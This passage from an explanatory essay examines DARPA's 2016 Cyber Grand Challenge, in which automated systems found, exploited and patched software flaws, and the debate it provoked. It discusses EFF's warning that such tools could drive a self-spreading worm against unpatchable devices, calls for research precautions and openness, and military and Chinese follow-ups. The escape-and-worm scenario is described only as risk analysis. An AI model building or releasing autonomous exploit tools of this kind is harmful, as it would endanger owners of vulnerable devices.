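Aitel had already passed on a much harsher verdict from someone he called "Bob the Hacker", who complained that the contest had sidetracked many of the world's most productive program analysis teams, and that "all we learned is that lcamtuf is good at computers" (Aitel (2017), in *CGC vs Common Sense*). Lcamtuf is Zalewski, the author of AFL. The joke is anonymous and second-hand, but Shoshitaishvili's figures on finding crashes give it some support. However, the contest machines also had to turn crashes into working proofs and write patches, which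 AFL does not do.

The contest data are least helpful on the third question, because a machine that never proved a flaw may have missed it, or may have found a crash and failed to build an attack.

### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

In a commentary, Brookings doubted that even a perfect machine would help most defenders much, arguing that the problem facing a company's security staff is "seldom technological". If a machine finds a flaw in a commercial product, the customer usually has to wait for the vendor to publish a patch, because vendors seldom let customers alter the code. Staff then often have to wait for an approved time to install it, which may come only once a week or month. They also have to avoid disrupting fragile equipment. Some network owners forbid even routine scans in case they bring down an old server that does something important, "though no one is quite sure what".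 Industrial control systems may run code from the 1990s or earlier.

The contest did reproduce one of these costs, downtime. Price and colleagues took each patched program out of service for a round, partly to imitate real downtime, which is expensive and which companies rarely tolerate. The objection about access to the code is also weaker if the vendor owns the machine, as Microsoft would in the case Lee had in mind, though Microsoft's customers would still have to install the patch.

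DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offers evidence on both the Grand Challenge's realism and this bottleneck. It used real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. On average, they submitted a patch within 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

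So later machines could do on real code what the 2016 machines had done on small programs. This supports Walker's comparison with Stanley, but it does not show that the 2016 machines would have coped with real code, because the later ones had large language models. The old equipment was also still in use. CyberScoop quoted DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, on the "ancient digital scaffolding" that still held everything up.

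The machines in the AI Cyber Challenge also fixed fewer flaws than they found. According to DARPA, they left 11 of the planted flaws they had found unpatched. The contest did not cover the stage that worried Brookings most, when a patch exists but a company still has to install it.

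## The fear: the same tools could attack on their own

Every machine in the final built attacks as well as patches. On the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published an essay on what might happen if someone turned such a machine on the internet. In it, lawyer Nate Cardozo and technologists Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula called the contest "very cool, very innovative", but also thought it "could have been a little dangerous".

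Eckersley and Gillula had raised the problem ten weeks earlier with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as recorded in its notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016). They gave the example of the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student wrote to gauge the size of the internet, but which crashed it for several days. To do the same damage in 2016, they said, a malicious program would have to attack hundreds of flaws in different systems. A successful contest machine could, in principle, find those flaws on its own.

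### From finding flaws to spreading a worm

The essay starts with the benefits. Attackers usually have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Tools that scanned all exposed software and helped to patch it could reduce that advantage. The essay presents this research as only a small step beyond the fuzzing that Google and Microsoft already did.

But they expected the same kind of tool to start writing and launching exploits. An attacker could then build a worm that found new zero-days as it spread, and someone might even do so by accident. The obvious defence would be automatic patching. The authors thought this would often fail, because many devices are hard or impossible to patch:

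- Some hold their software on a chip that nobody can update without physically connecting to it.
- Some could accept an update over the network, but the manufacturer never set up a way to send one.
- Some stay in use long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, a problem for which the authors blamed Android phone makers, mobile carriers and Google.

Another option is to filter out attacks in the network before they reach the device. People familiar with the contest had told EFF that this might be one of its long-term aims. But a filter has to read the traffic, so it works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the network's owner decrypts it on the way, and both create security problems. Manufacturers could also release a worm that patched devices as it spread, but EFF warned that this would alarm users who did not expect it and might break American computer crime law.

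The final step in the argument is that automation would make it worthwhile to attack obscure devices. Finding a way into an unpopular internet-connected thermostat might take a hacker days or weeks, and the reward would be control of a few not very useful devices, so a skilled attacker would probably spend the time on something else. With a tool that finds and exploits flaws in any software it encounters, the attacker could go after a whole class of devices at once, such as everything with a certain type of processor. The argument's examples of things already online were Barbie dolls, tea kettles, petrol pumps and traffic lights.

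Brumley's Debian study partly supports the point about cost, since his group put the price of an exploit at $21. But the study tested ordinary Linux programs, and a thermostat's software may be harder to obtain and to run in an analysis tool.

The final is weaker evidence that such a worm is possible. The machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. The referee also gave each machine a copy of the program to study and launched the attacks, whereas a worm would have to get the program and launch the attacks without help. Simonite reported that the machines were the size of wardrobes and needed water cooling, and a worm spreading between kettles could hardly bring that much computing power with it. An attacker would more likely use large computers to find flaws and then send out finished attacks, which is still dangerous but easier to disrupt than a worm that needs no outside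 help.

### Precautions in proportion to the risk

EFF did not want the research to stop, and doubted that anyone could stop it, but it wanted researchers to take precautions in proportion to the risk. Biologists do this when they wear a mask and gloves for some experiments and use a sealed, negative-pressure chamber for riskier ones. Security researchers' precautions might range from encrypting their disks to working only on computers with no network connection.

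The essay lists questions that researchers should ask about a tool before choosing precautions. For the 2016 machines, the answers would be roughly as follows:

| Question | Answer for the 2016 machines |
|---|---|
| How hard would it be to turn a defensive tool into an attacking one? | The machines already attacked |
| Does the tool need a copy of the program? | Yes, and the referee supplied one |
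| Does it only find weak points, or does it also build exploits? | It also builds exploits |
| Which systems does it target, and how common are they? | DECREE, which ran no real services |
| What is the worst that could happen if it leaked or escaped? | Its finished attacks would fail elsewhere, but someone could adapt its methods |

EFF also wanted the field to hold a "virtual" conference modelled on Asilomar, the 1975 meeting in California where geneticists discussed how to work safely with recombinant DNA. The conference would draw up guidelines for research on autonomous hacking and reassure the public that the field was proceeding thoughtfully. EFF preferred this to outside regulation. In Slashdot's *'Mayhem' Wins $2M In DARPA's AI Hacking Contest, Draws EFF Scrutiny*, Eckersley asked whether such research needed a safety protocol.

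The essay did not name a host or a date for its proposed meeting to agree on safety rules, and it is unclear whether anyone took up the proposal. Researchers were invited to discuss the contest in print in February 2017, when IEEE, the engineers' professional association, called for papers for a magazine issue entitled "Hacking without Humans" (IEEE, 2017).

### The charge of moral panic

Some of the press coverage was sympathetic. In a Fortune report, *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*, Morris (2016) highlighted that a machine can find a flaw fairly easily, but patching it on every device is harder. Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016) presented EFF's warning alongside Walker's statement about proof of principle.

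A scathing column in Engadget's *Hacking and AI* (2016) called the essay "histrionic", compared it to a campaign against sex robots and described the contest as "just a glorified bug-finding competition". Its main argument was that people with bad intentions do not follow rules. It also quoted ForAllSecure's answer to a question about how close Mayhem was to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. The team said it had taught Mayhem to find, exploit and patch bugs, and that Mayhem could not teach itself anything more.

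Neither point weakens EFF's argument much. The precautions were for researchers, whose tools criminals might steal or copy, and nobody expected the criminals to adopt them. A worm also does not need general intelligence, and the 1988 worm had none.

ForAllSecure made a better case for the research itself. Its team said that people who work only on defence will always be trying to catch up with attackers. The team also imagined hardening the software of a careless manufacturer's smart fridge without breaking it. This would help with devices that have poor software, though someone would still have to install the hardened version, the difficulty EFF had described.

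### DECREE as a safeguard

EFF thought the contest machines needed no extra precautions because they were built for DECREE, the contest's own operating system. Anyone who wanted to use them against ordinary laptops or phones would first have to modify them significantly. DECREE was therefore the main safeguard, as DARPA had intended, though it also made sceptics doubt the results.

DECREE protected well against a finished attack escaping, but less well against reuse of the methods. AFL was already a tool for ordinary software, and ForAllSecure's engineer later used Mayhem to find flaws in objdump. That result counts against both the sceptics and EFF's reassurance, because it showed that the technology worked on real software.

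The authors did not expect the safeguard to last. They asked what would happen if, a few years later, a new round of the contest used common software, and said designers should plan for the risks before then. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge did use such software.

### Walker's case for openness

Walker had answered the question about misuse in July, before the essay came out, in Nextgov's *It’ll Be Brains vs. Bots in Vegas Cyberwar Sponsored by the Pentagon* (2016). He said that all security tools were dual use and that they "become defensive through openness". He argued that if everyone had the software, misuse would not be feasible, because defenders would already have patched any bug it could find. He hoped that connected products would one day carry a sticker naming the machine that had checked their security and the machine that would guard it in future. After the final, he repeated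 to Simonite that openness was often what separated defence from attack.

DARPA promised to keep permanently, on a public server, all the software that the machines wrote. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report published by the National Science and Technology Council in October 2016, confirmed that this code was available as open source so that others could take it apart and learn from it.

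However, the code that the machines wrote consisted of patched programs and attacks on them, not the machines' own software. Researchers on either side could study the examples, but attackers could not use them directly because they only worked on DECREE. The release also gave small manufacturers no tool for checking their own products. It was therefore fairly safe, but too limited to test Walker's argument, which depends on defenders having the tools.

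Suppose instead that someone publishes a complete machine. The attacker and the defender can both run it on the same program and will probably find many of the same flaws. The defender has to run the machine first, produce a working patch and get it installed on every copy, whereas the attacker needs only one unpatched copy. A large software company can manage much of this by checking a program before releasing it. The maker of the thermostat may have no way to send a patch, or may have gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, its installation can be delayed, as Brookings described.

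Walker's argument is therefore strongest for software that someone still maintains, and EFF's for devices that nobody can update. Making the tools public could make maintained software safer but leave those devices more exposed, since the same tools would work on both.

Eckersley and Gillula of EFF also had doubts about sharing. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley says people should share AI programs openly only if they are sure the programs will not face strong evolutionary pressures. Otherwise, an aggressive program might reproduce quickly and become dominant. Gillula thought open sharing might be less risky if a program ran only on proprietary hardware. They were talking about AI in general, and their essay does not oppose publication. But its question about leaked source code only makes sense if the code is secret.

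Secrecy also offered limited protection. AFL was already free to download, and EFF accepted that many groups could build such systems if they wanted to. EFF also warned that even a computer with no network connection is hard to protect against the most resourceful thieves.

### What policy bodies said

Official comment on the contest was sparse and mostly favourable. The White House report gave the contest one paragraph, citing it as evidence that AI could help find and fix flaws. The report said AI would play a growing part in defensive and offensive cyber operations, and recommended that agencies consider how AI and cybersecurity affect each other. It discussed autonomous weapons separately, focusing on lethal force and humanitarian law.

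A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), came slightly closer to EFF's concern. Its safety chapter said that highly autonomous cybersecurity systems needed further study and gave the contest as an example. A few lines later, it called for research on ways to confine AI systems during evaluation. That recommendation concerned future systems that might rewrite their own software, but it was close to EFF's question about a tool escaping onto the internet.

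The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, published a study of autonomy in June, two months before the final. The board wanted US Cyber Command to build an automated system for responding to cyber attacks, at about $50 million a year for two to three years. It named another DARPA programme, Plan X, as a partner. The system would work out ways to stop an attack, check each one against the law and the rules of engagement, and in some cases act on its own.

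This proposal shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack. The Board presented the system as protection, but the system would rely on sensors hidden inside the attacker's networks, and its responses could target the attacker's infrastructure. The Board also expected adversaries to restrict their autonomous systems less than the United States did, and it wanted the Pentagon to speed up, whereas EFF wanted researchers to pause and think about precautions.

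After the final, defence officials mainly concluded that they needed more automation. Steven Walker, DARPA's deputy director (not the Walker who ran the contest), said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smart People and Smart Machines* that attacks would soon take minutes or seconds and that people alone could not defend the Pentagon's networks. *Understanding and Securing DoD Weapon Systems* (Booher, 2017) reported that by February 2017 DARPA, Cyber Command, the Air Force and the Navy were investing in tools from the contest. The stated aim was to secure the military's own weapon systems, but Cyber Command also carries out cyber operations, and a tool that finds flaws in American weapons could presumably find them in other countries' weapons too.

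The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) considered cyber operations and autonomous weapons together. Its 2017 paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, drew on contributions from experts at a meeting UNIDIR held on cyber, AI and autonomy in November 2015. The meeting took place nine months before EFF's essay, so it was not a response to the Asilomar proposal.

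### What the United States and China did next

After watching Mayhem lose to human teams in 2016, the security writer Bruce Schneier guessed that machines would routinely beat people within about a decade. DARPA never repeated the event, and Schneier (2022), in *Robot Hacking Games*, found this inexplicable. He thought research on the separate tasks of finding, exploiting and patching flaws was no substitute for a contest that combined them.

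China had held at least seven such contests since 2017. The first included one team each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but the later ones were open only to Chinese teams, from universities, the military and companies such as Baidu and Tencent. The People's Liberation Army increasingly hosted them. Schneier, who follows the field closely, had not known about the contests until Dakota Cary, a Chinese-speaking analyst at a research centre in Washington, wrote a report on them.

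A problem for Walker's argument is that DARPA could choose to be open about its own contest but could not make anyone else do the same. Other countries could learn from what it published and keep their own results secret. Schneier said the Chinese army would be the first to find out whether automation favoured defenders. He still expected that it would, at least in the short term, because human weaknesses caused much of the defenders' disadvantage.
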